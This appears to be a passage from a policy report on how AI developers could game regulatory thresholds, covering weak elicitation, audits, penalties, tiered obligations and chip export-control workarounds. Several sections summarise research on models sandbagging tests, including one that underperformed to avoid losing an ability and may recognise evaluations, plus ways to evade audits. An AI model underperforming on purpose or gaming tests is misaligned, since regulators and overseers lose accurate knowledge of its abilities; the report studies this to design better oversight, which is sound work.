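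However, such a rule also covers more harmless models, including large ones with no dangerous skills. The regulator must also estimate what it would cost developers to manipulate each extra feature, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld found that the losses from misjudging those costs can grow quickly as features are added. A second measure is therefore worth adding mainly when it catches a workaround that the first misses. Pretraining loss would add little to a compute threshold, because developers can get around both with reinforcement learning, whereas a capability test measures the gains from reinforcement learning directly.

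## Protecting test results: sandbagging, audits and penalties

A capability test can measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model, but a regulator can trust a low score only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Under a threshold rule, the developer often runs the test, decides how much effort to put into it and gains from a low score. A developer that pays for many attempts and the best tools when it publishes a programming benchmark to attract customers has a reason to stop early when it tests whether the model can help with weapons.

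Test results already affect legal duties. The three state laws require large developers to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities, and the EU can weigh benchmark results when deciding whether a model carries systemic risk.

A model can score below its ability because the testers did too little to draw that ability out (weak elicitation). It can also score low because of *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance that either the developer arranges or the model produces by itself. The score alone seldom shows which happened.

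### Weak elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much scores depend on the compute that testers allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare, giving each model progressively more tokens per task and recording how its results changed.

For cybersecurity, they estimated the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best models could manage tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. With fewer than 30 million tokens, none could complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

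Suppose obligations begin when a model can complete eight-hour cybersecurity tasks. The same model would be exempt if the developer tested it with 2.5 million tokens and covered if the developer tested it with 50 million. The developer could therefore avoid the obligations without lying and without the model hiding its abilities.

A fixed budget also becomes less adequate over time, because newer models gain more from extra compute. For models released over the past year, AISI found that cybersecurity ability rose about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as in programming.

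A rule could therefore require developers to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, and to report the score at every budget. AISI is developing a similar standard called a minimum informative budget. Such tests can be expensive, so AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. A regulator that accepted these predictions would need to check them against some full-length tests. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to choose the forecasting method that gave the most favourable results.

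### Sandbagging arranged by the developer

In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary questions. They also trained models to hide particular abilities from anyone without a password, and got models to aim for a chosen score. These results suggest that a developer could produce a score just below a threshold, and that good results on harmless benchmarks would not expose the manipulation. The experiments do not show that any company has done this.

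Sandbagging is difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team of auditors try to identify the underperforming ones. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods that examined only the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

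A little extra training worked better. Even one correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That ambiguity matters much more for punishing a developer than for classifying its model. If extra training raises a score from 55 to 65, the model has the ability whether the developer hid it or failed to find it, and a rule with a threshold of 60 should cover the model. To penalize the developer for deception, the regulator also needs evidence of intent. It is therefore sensible to let auditors retrain a copy of the model and classify the model by the higher score, and to decide fault separately.

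### Sandbagging by the model itself

A model may also underperform without anyone at the company wanting it to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and let them find a document about its consequences. In one version, a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34% in that version, compared with 99% when a high score had no such consequence. Other models' scores fell less. The models in effect responded to a threshold rule, although the test was artificial and the models are now old.

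Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of behaviour in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*. They built more than 1,000 scenarios to test for seven kinds of risk, including deception, reward hacking and gaming of evaluations, and examined the answers and written reasoning of 11 open-weight reasoning models. The rate of risky behaviour ranged from 14.45% to 72.72% across the models. These figures combine all seven risks, so they do not show how often the models sandbagged.

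Newer models had much lower rates. These models may behave better, but Kumarage and colleagues suggest they may also have become better at recognising tests and adapting to them. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret, for the same reason that a low score on a capability test is.

A fine cannot deter a model, and a developer that benefits from a low score has little reason to investigate why the score is low. If the law punishes only deliberate deception, the developer may prefer not to know. California's SB 53, for example, does not penalise false statements about risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that ran a brief test and honestly reported the result could probably rely on that exception. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring specific checks for sandbagging and penalising developers that omit them. An auditor can establish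 whether a developer ran a check much more easily than why a model scored low.

### The best test when subjects can fake the result

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, worked out how to design a test when the subject can fake what the test measures. In their model, each subject has a true state, such as a danger score, and can secretly make the test register a different state, at some loss to itself. The subject always wants approval, while the regulator wants to approve only subjects that meet its standard. The regulator chooses in advance how likely each result is to lead to approval.

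If nobody could fake results, the regulator would want the most informative test, which would measure every model's danger score exactly, and would exempt models scoring below 60. When subjects can fake results, Perez-Richet and Skreta proved that the best test sets a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about. Subjects that deserve approval then fake results to meet the stricter standard. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. The test also gives other subjects a small chance of approval without faking, to make faking less attractive.

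In the running example, where exemption is worth $10 million and hiding a point costs $1 million, the stricter standard is enough, because a line at 50 separates harmless models from dangerous ones. The chance of approval becomes useful when exemption is worth $80 million, because at that value even the strictest possible line left half of the dangerous models exempt.

For example, a developer whose model scores 70 could fake a score of zero for $70 million and win an exemption worth $80 million, for a profit of $10 million. If the regulator gives models that honestly score 70 a 12.5% chance of exemption, that chance is also worth $10 million, so the developer no longer gains by faking. The chance needed to remove the gain from faking is 25% for a model at 60 and falls steadily to zero at 80. Developers of harmless models still fake a score of zero and are always exempt, provided that they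 would not gain more by showing one of the scores in between.

| Design, with exemption worth $80 million | Share of all models wrongly exempt | Harmless models wrongly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate test with a line at 60 | 40% | None |
| Line just above zero | 20% | None |
| Line just above zero, with a chance of exemption for honest scores from 60 to 80 | 2.5% | None |

These figures come from applying the theorem to the invented example, assuming that developers stay honest when they are indifferent between honesty and gaming. Accuracy alone does little in this example, since even the most accurate test catches no dangerous models when used with the obvious threshold.

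The design would be hard to adopt in law. A regulator would have to exempt some models it knows to be dangerous, and the test would work only if developers of harmless models faked their results, at an average cost of $30 million each. A government could hardly design a safety test that depends on this, though it can tolerate a developer shrinking its training run to meet a strict threshold.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also study a regulator that can sometimes detect falsification. The regulator can then give less weight to suspicious results, which further discourages faking. This works only if the test reports more than a pass or fail. For AI tests, discouraging faking in this way seems much more practical than giving away exemptions, and it depends on audits and penalties.

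### When a penalty deters hiding

The basic condition comes from the economics of crime. Let *q* be the chance that the regulator detects hiding, *F* the penalty and *G* the developer's gain. A developer that cares only about its expected profit will not hide if

*q × F > G*

In the running example, *G* is at most $10 million, and it is highest for a model just above the line, which needs to hide almost nothing. A $1 million penalty would not deter that model's developer even if detection were certain, because the developer would pay $1 million and keep $10 million. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could lose $1.5 billion to a 3% fine, so it is deterred once the chance of detection exceeds 0.67%, or about one in 150.

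This assumes that the developer keeps the gain after the regulator catches it, for example because it has already sold the model for a year. If detection comes early enough to cancel the whole exemption, the developer gains only if it isn't caught, and the condition becomes *q × F > (1 − q) × G*. A $1 million penalty then works only if the chance of detection is above 91%.

The next table applies the simpler condition to the maximum penalties in current laws, again assuming a gain of 10 million and treating dollars and euros as equal.

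| Penalty | Maximum amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California, New York or Illinois | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| A first violation in all three states | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| Five violations in New York or Illinois | $13 million | 77% |
| EU, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | 67% |
| EU, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | 3.3% |
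| EU, turnover of €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 0.67% |

The state penalties are too small to matter by themselves unless a court counts one scheme as many violations. The EU's penalties are large enough to deter the biggest companies but are much weaker for a small laboratory, which would need to face a two-in-three chance of detection to be deterred. These figures all assume the maximum penalty. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the required chances of detection would be ten times as high, and the penalty would not deter the smallest companies even if detection were certain.

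A gain of $10 million is also probably too low for a leading developer. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $50 billion and expects a tenth of it to come from a new model. If the obligations delayed that model by a month, the company could lose about $417 million in sales. Even with a $1.5 billion fine, the regulator would need a 28% chance of detecting the deception to deter it. A regulator can lower the chance needed by shortening the delay or raising the fine.

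Developers need less deterrence when they have an affordable honest alternative. If they can really remove the danger for $1.5 million a point, as in the previous section, hiding it saves them at most about $3.3 million compared with their best honest choice, so an expected penalty of that size would be enough.

### Reputational and market costs

The main objection to this calculation is that it leaves out losses other than the fine. A developer caught faking a safety test might lose customers, employees and investors, and legislators might impose stricter rules. If *R* stands for these losses, the condition becomes *q × (F + R) > G*. With a $1 million fine, a gain of $10 million and a 10% chance of detection, the developer is deterred if the other losses exceed $99 million. That is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

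Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how large these losses can become. The company fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs. The case also shows that reputation is a weak safeguard, since Volkswagen sold such cars in the United States for about six years before regulators exposed them in 2015.

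Concern for their reputation probably deters large AI developers from crude fraud, such as inventing test results or training a model to fail, because too many employees would know. It deters weak elicitation much less. A company that stopped a test at 2.5 million tokens can say it was saving money or following common practice, and few customers would leave over that explanation. The regulator needs rules about testing effort mainly because fines and loss of reputation can't punish conduct that looks reasonable.

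### Audits that a company can plan around

Raising the chance of detection takes more than frequent audits. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a performance measure every six months for six years. The company wants to report a high value, and an auditor checks some of its 12 reports against the truth. Burnat and Davidson based the setting on EU rules for online platforms, but it resembles repeated safety testing after a model's release.

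The auditor allows for random error. It flags a report if the gap between the reported and the true value exceeds

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the reported value and *n* is the number of cases behind it. At a reported value of 50%, the permitted gap is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company can therefore exaggerate more if it collects less evidence.

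The table shows how five ways of gaming the reports fared against an auditor that checked every third report on dates known in advance.

| What the company does | Result under regular audits | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Adds five points to every report | Caught at the first audit | Auditing earlier |
| Reports the best of five estimates | Caught after 2.7 rounds on average | Fixing the method in advance |
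| Reports the value from two rounds earlier | Caught after 6.4 rounds on average, counting a run without detection as 12 | Checking dates in the records |
| Adds five points and cuts the cases from 1,000 to 100 | Never caught | Requiring a minimum number of cases |
| Adds five points only when no audit is due | Never caught | Keeping the audit dates secret |

Burnat and Davidson tested the last two remedies. The others in the table are suggestions based on how each strategy works. With a minimum of 500 cases, the first audit caught the company that had cut its sample, but the rule would also flag an honest company with few cases. When the auditor picked four dates at random and kept them secret, a company that exaggerated every time was caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed the dates was caught after 2.1.

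Another policy started with two audits and then checked every report once the auditor saw a suspicious gap. Against constant exaggeration, this halved misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with regular audits. It failed against a company that knew the dates of the first two audits and reported honestly on those dates, because nothing triggered the extra checks.

The same arithmetic applies to capability tests. If a model passes about half of its attempts, 100 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a true five-point difference from chance. Detecting that difference takes at least 385 attempts, if they are independent. A rule that sets a passing score but not the number of attempts therefore lets developers exaggerate how safe a model is.

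The benchmark has no payoffs, so it cannot show which of these strategies a real company would choose. The penalty needed to deter cheating can still be calculated by hand. If four of the 12 rounds are secretly audited, a company that cheats once has a one-in-three chance of being audited in that round. If an audit always detects cheating, the penalty has to exceed three times the gain from cheating.

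### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually seen models briefly and late. In September 2026, METR (2026) summarised a pre-release assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

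Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because the model can cause harm earlier, while its developer is using it internally. A final test could not have prevented OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, because the hack happened much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot test from outside.

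Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic could not publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators could examine it and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

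METR's first reports showed both the value of this access and its limits. They examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a capability for which the company has set an early warning threshold. In a review published on 8 May, before Anthropic announced the closer access on 15 October, METR (2026) could say only that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey cited in the report provided little evidence about overall risk.

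With the new access, METR reached a more specific conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

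Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording may not have been an attempt to game the threshold. But the public report did not show how close the estimate was to two, which an evaluator with access to the private version could have seen.

The public still cannot check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted information.

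OpenAI followed in November with a four-organisation pilot, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine a large reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

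*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

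The restriction on conversations could make sandbagging much harder to detect, because test records may show that a team stopped at a low budget, but employees are more likely to know why. The right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, though a reader would learn only that something was missing.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners.

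Under the audit condition, embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection, but redactions can reduce the reputational damage from what they find. The evaluators cannot impose fines. Their access is also limited in time and scope, so a company could behave differently where nobody is looking, as the one in the simulation did. A law could strengthen the arrangement by guaranteeing access and letting evaluators give the unredacted evidence to a regulator that keeps it confidential.

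### Auditing compute disclosures

Audits can also protect compute figures, which developers currently estimate themselves. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect developers who split or alter their workloads to avoid regulation. Their monitoring would help less with a developer that owns its data centres.

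*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a broader system in which each company would log everything its chips do, including who started each job and which model and data it used. The company would then sort the work into categories, such as serving customers and improving capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify the totals.

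Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to game if companies were under pressure to slow down. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even against determined attempts to mislead, though this figure is for a proposed system rather than a working one.

How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. In one example, a company discloses that it uses 20% of its compute to improve capabilities. If the error is 6% of that amount, the true share could be 21.2%. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the true share could be 26%, nearly a third more than it disclosed.

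Similar accuracy would be valuable for training thresholds, although Dean and Larsen's estimate concerns how companies divide their compute and may not apply to those thresholds. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 0.99 × 10^25 would be within the EU's 30% tolerance for estimates, but an audit accurate to 6% would detect the underreporting.

Dean and Larsen are especially worried that a company could, without lying outright, use outside compute that its logs do not cover or describe work that improves capabilities as something else. They therefore want companies to state that they do neither, which would make a later discovery easier to punish. They suggest first putting these disclosures in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, then moving them as soon as possible to financial reports or a law with serious penalties. The audit condition supports the move, since a $1 million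 fine would rarely outweigh the value of hiding a large training run.

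## Choosing between a single line, tiers and a gradual scale

Audits and fines make hiding more expensive. A regulator can also reduce what developers gain by hiding if it makes the obligations begin less abruptly. With a single line, all the extra obligations apply as soon as a model reaches the line. Economists call such a jump a *notch*. In the running example, the notch at 60 makes lowering a model's score from 60 to 59.9 worth $10 million.

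### Who moves when obligations jump

Let *J* be the jump in obligations at a line *L*, *s* a model's true score and *c* the cost of hiding one point. A developer above the line gains by hiding if

*c* × (*s* − *L*) < *J*

Every developer within *J/c* points of the line therefore moves, and those further away don't. Those who move stop just below the line, because hiding more points would cost money and gain nothing. In the running example, developers of models scoring between 60 and 70 all report about 59.9. Among a hundred models, the one-point band below the line would normally hold one model but now holds 11, and the ten bands above the line hold none. This excess on the favourable side is called *bunching*, and regulators can use it as a statistical sign of gaming.

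The developers who move spend *J*/2 each on average, so total spending on hiding is *J*²/2*c* per hundred models, or $50 million here. Doubling the jump quadruples the total, because twice as many developers move and each spends twice as much on average. A regulator who adds another duty at an existing line therefore gives developers more reason to avoid all the duties already there.

### Responses to notches in other fields

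Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these laws using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They added the legal threshold to a standard economic model, in which more talented managers run larger firms, and estimated the model's main quantities from the data. They found that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. For a firm with exactly 50 employees, that is slightly more than one average employee's pay.

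This method would appeal to an AI regulator because it infers the value of exemption from firms' behavior, and firms have a reason to exaggerate that value when asked. But it needs data on many firms, and only tens of models are likely to be near an AI threshold. The French case is most like the states' $500 million revenue line, since both depend on company size. A fast-growing AI company is less likely to hold its revenue below that line, however. If its revenue would otherwise double from $400 million to $800 million in a year, staying below $500 million would mean giving up over $300 million in sales.

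Fuel-economy ratings are a closer parallel to capability tests, because an official test gives each car a number that engineers can improve with small changes to the car. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls, and the fuel-economy labels that new US cars must carry. They found that carmakers manipulated their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment.

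AI developers could probably do the same with a test they run themselves. But a small change that really improves a car's fuel economy saves a little fuel, whereas a developer can lower a model's test score without making the model any safer. The car evidence therefore shows how precisely firms can aim for a line, but it is a weaker guide to how much harm they do by reaching it.

### Making the burden rise gradually

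A gradual scale removes the jump in burden. Suppose the burden is zero for a model scoring 55 and rises evenly to $10 million for one scoring slightly more than 65. If hiding a point costs $1 million, the developer loses money by doing it, because each hidden point saves slightly less than that. In general, the scale has to be wider than *J/c*, where *J* is the total rise in burden and *c* is the cost of hiding a point. For a $10 million rise, the scale must cover more than 10 points if hiding costs $1 million a point, and more than 20 if it costs $0.5 million.

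A scale that is too steep can be only slightly better than a single line. Suppose the regulator spreads the burden over the ten points from 55 to 65, and hiding actually costs $0.5 million a point. Developers save more than they spend on each point they hide within that range, so they lower their scores to 55. Even the developer of a model scoring just under 75 can do this for less than $10 million, so 15% of all models are wrongly exempt. A single line at 60 would wrongly exempt 20% at the same hiding cost. A regulator who is unsure of the hiding cost should therefore set the scale's width using the lowest plausible estimate.

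Hu and colleagues showed that any single line leads to errors when hiding costs differ between developers. A wide scale also removes these errors. If hiding a point costs some developers $0.5 million and others $2 million, a scale slightly wider than 20 points gives neither group a reason to hide. The burden is then the same for two equally dangerous models, whoever developed them.

A gradual scale cannot eliminate gaming when hiding costs the developer nothing. Cutting a training run from 1.14 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP barely weakens the model and saves money, so a developer would do it for any reward. But a scale makes the reward much smaller. If the $10 million burden rose evenly with the logarithm of compute, from zero at 10^25 FLOP to the full amount at 10^26, this cut would save the developer about $0.57 million in obligations, compared with the full $10 million under a single line at 10^25.

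The drawback of a gradual scale is that it gives more developers a small incentive to trim their compute. A single line at 10^25 has little influence on a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25, who would have to give up two thirds of the compute to get under it. On a gradual scale, that developer also gains by trimming a little. The scale replaces a large distortion for a few developers with a slight one for many, which is probably a good trade when small cuts hardly affect capability or danger.

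### Dividing obligations into tiers

Legislators more often use tiers, which are several smaller jumps. Suppose $5 million of the obligations begin at 55 and the other $5 million at 65. At each line, only developers within five points gain by hiding, and they spend $2.5 million each on average. Total spending on hiding is $25 million per hundred models, half the total for a single $10 million jump. With *n* equal tiers, the total falls to $50 million divided by *n*.

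The lines must be far enough apart. If they were two points apart, a developer just above the upper line could get under both for little more than $2 million and avoid the full $10 million. In this example they need to be at least five points apart, or ten if some developers can hide a point for $0.5 million, so the ten-point spacing used here is enough in both cases.

The table compares the designs when hiding costs $1 million a point. Figures are rounded, and amounts are in millions of dollars per hundred models. Dangerous models should bear $400 million of obligations in total. Each scale is slightly wider than stated so that nobody gains by hiding.

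| Design | Spent on hiding | Obligations borne by harmless models | Obligations that dangerous models escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line at 60 | 50, all for dangerous models | 0 | 100 |
| Single line at 50 | 50, all for harmless models | 0 | 0 |
| Tiers at 55 and 65 | 25, half for each | 0 | 50 |
| Scale from 55 to 65 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Scale from 50 to 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The single line at 50 and the scale from 50 to 60 both cost developers of harmless models $50 million and impose full obligations on every dangerous model. Under the single line, developers spend that money on looking safer, and a developer who refuses to hide anything is wrongly covered. They spend it on tests and reports under the scale, and honest developers are no worse off than others. A regulator who would have chosen the lower line to allow for gaming should therefore prefer the scale if the obligations can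 be divided.

### Obligations that cannot be divided

The table treats obligations as an amount of money, but regulators impose duties, and only some of these can be increased in small steps. A regulator can gradually raise the number of attempts in a capability test, the computing budget for each attempt, the frequency of reports or the size of a fee. It cannot require half of an outside audit, although it could require one every three years instead of every year. Security is even harder to divide, because if a developer protects a model's parameters against casual thieves but not professionals, the professionals can take the whole model.

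For duties of this kind, the regulator has to accept a notch somewhere, but it can keep each notch small by placing each indivisible duty at its own line. Reporting might begin at a low score, audits at a higher one and strict security higher still. A developer near the audit line would then save only the cost of the audit by hiding its true score.

A scale also requires accurate measurements over its whole range. With a single line, a regulator can ignore a 30% error in the compute estimate for a model far above the line. On a scale, the same error changes the burden for any model in the range, though by only about $1.1 million if the $10 million burden is spread over a tenfold increase in compute. Disputes would be more common, but each would involve less money. For a small regulator with few technical staff, two or three tiers may be easier to manage than a continuous scale.

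The state laws already have two tiers, with lighter duties for frontier developers below the revenue line. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend this kind of flexibility in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They argue that moving a threshold is often a poor way to relieve a particular group of developers, and suggest lighter requirements, exclusions or a process for granting exemptions instead. For example, a developer might be released from some duties if its model has been in use for months without contributing to the risk in question.

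### Tiers that depend on a second feature

Favourable categories create notches of their own, which can do harm, as Japan's fuel-economy rules show. The rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets changed in steps, so a carmaker could get an easier target for a car just below a weight step by making it heavier. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that vehicle weight increased in response. They also compared cars sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012, after the government introduced a subsidy for cars that exceeded their targets.

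In a conference draft of the study, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10% of Japanese vehicles bunched at the weight steps. Heavier cars harm other people, for example by causing worse injuries in a collision. They put this additional harm at $1,500 for each car whose weight had changed, or $700 million a year across the market, which implies about 470,000 such cars a year.

Japanese lawmakers used weight to adjust the rule for different kinds of car and did not intend to influence weight itself. AI legislators do something similar when they reduce duties for small firms, research projects or open models. Arnold and Bernardo list an exclusion for open-source developers among the common ones and say lawmakers should be able to revise it. Such an exclusion could reward a developer for publishing the parameters of a dangerous model, and nobody can withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.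 The model would then face lighter rules while posing a greater risk, as a heavier car does. Before adding a category with lighter duties, legislators should ask what would happen if developers deliberately moved into it.

### Requiring every condition or any one of them

Many rules combine several features. Suppose getting under a compute line would cost a developer $8 million, getting under a revenue line would cost $30 million, and exemption is worth $10 million.

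- If the rule covers only developers that exceed **both** lines, this developer needs to get under just one. It cuts its compute for $8 million and gains $2 million overall.
- If the rule covers developers that exceed **either** line, it has to get under both. That would cost $38 million, so the developer stays covered.

A rule that covers a model only if it meets every condition is as hard to escape as its easiest condition. Adding another condition can make the rule easier to game but never harder. A rule that covers a model if it meets any one condition can only become harder to game as the regulator adds conditions. Escaping it takes at most the combined effort of escaping each condition separately, and less if one change reduces several features at once. A smaller training run, for example, might reduce both compute and test scores.

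The upper tier of the state laws applies only to companies that meet both the revenue and compute conditions, so a large company can still avoid it by limiting compute. For example, a company with $50 billion in revenue is exempt if all its models stay just below 10^26 operations.

Legislators could hardly fix this by covering companies that exceed either line, because every retailer with over $500 million in sales would then have to write a safety framework for frontier AI. An "either" rule works only when each feature is a reason for concern by itself, as high training compute and a dangerous test result are. Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing those two, with compute as the first filter, but the pair works as an "either" rule only if the regulator can also test models below the compute line.

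In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that a revenue line spares small firms. They wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has an interest in the outcome. They point out that small teams can raise large sums to train expensive models, so neither compute nor training cost reliably separates small companies from large ones. Training costs are also hard to assign when one firm builds on another's model, and Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. A company with high revenue, by contrast, can afford lawyers and auditors.

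These are good reasons to use revenue when deciding who can pay for compliance, but having few customers doesn't make a developer's model safer. Appenzeller and Perault would use revenue instead of compute, whereas Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Legislators can account for both safety and ability to pay by using compute and capability to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and revenue to decide how much paperwork the developer must do or how much public help it receives. The state laws do this only in part, because they also use revenue to decide who must follow a safety framework.

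The level of the revenue threshold also matters. According to Appenzeller and Perault, a proposal in Colorado would have exempted developers from certain requirements only if their revenue was $5 million or less, a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. Cutting revenue by a large amount is expensive, but a company just above the threshold needs to cut only a little. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company on course for $505 million might stay under the threshold by completing a $6 million contract in January instead of December. If the company keeps growing, this delays its extra duties by only a year.

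### Chips designed to fit the export limits

American export controls on AI chips show what can happen when a rule applies only to products that meet every condition. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800.

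Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by reducing its chips' data-transfer rate. Its A800 was essentially the restricted A100 with a slower connection, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, and Nvidia said openly that the chip met the government's "clear test". It later modified its H100 in the same way to make the H800. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* reports that these chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. Slowing the connection was the easier way to comply, and it let Nvidia leave the chips' processing performance unchanged.

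The government changed the rule a year later, after concluding that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains. It dropped the data-transfer condition and added a measure called performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip was now restricted if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or the new density threshold, according to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* reported that the government soon told Nvidia that restrictions on its most powerful data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800, applied immediately.

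The government added the density threshold to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. It could have tried lowering the performance threshold to 1,600 instead, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that alone would have covered old chips and gaming chips that officials did not want to restrict. The density threshold therefore applies only to chips with a performance of at least 1,600, and the rule is stricter for chips designed or marketed for data centres. The new rule can restrict a chip in two ways, but one of them requires the chip to meet two conditions. Legislators add such conditions to spare harmless products, and each one gives designers another way to avoid the restriction.

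The 2023 rule also introduced a tier between restricted and unrestricted chips. For chips in this tier, exporters to China must notify the government, which then has 25 days to decide whether they need a full licence. For data-centre chips, the tier covers those with performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below this tier. The specifications in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

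| Chip | Performance | Density | Nearest limit that it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 1.3% below the performance limit of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | 2.2% below the density limit of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 3.5% below the performance limit of 1,600 |

Three chips are too few for a statistical test, but each is just below a different limit, and Nvidia had already designed chips around the 2022 rule. Bunching had moved from the old line to the edges of the new tier. The tier still restricted performance more than the old line did. The H20's performance score is less than half the original threshold of 4,800, whereas Nvidia could leave the A800's processing performance above it.

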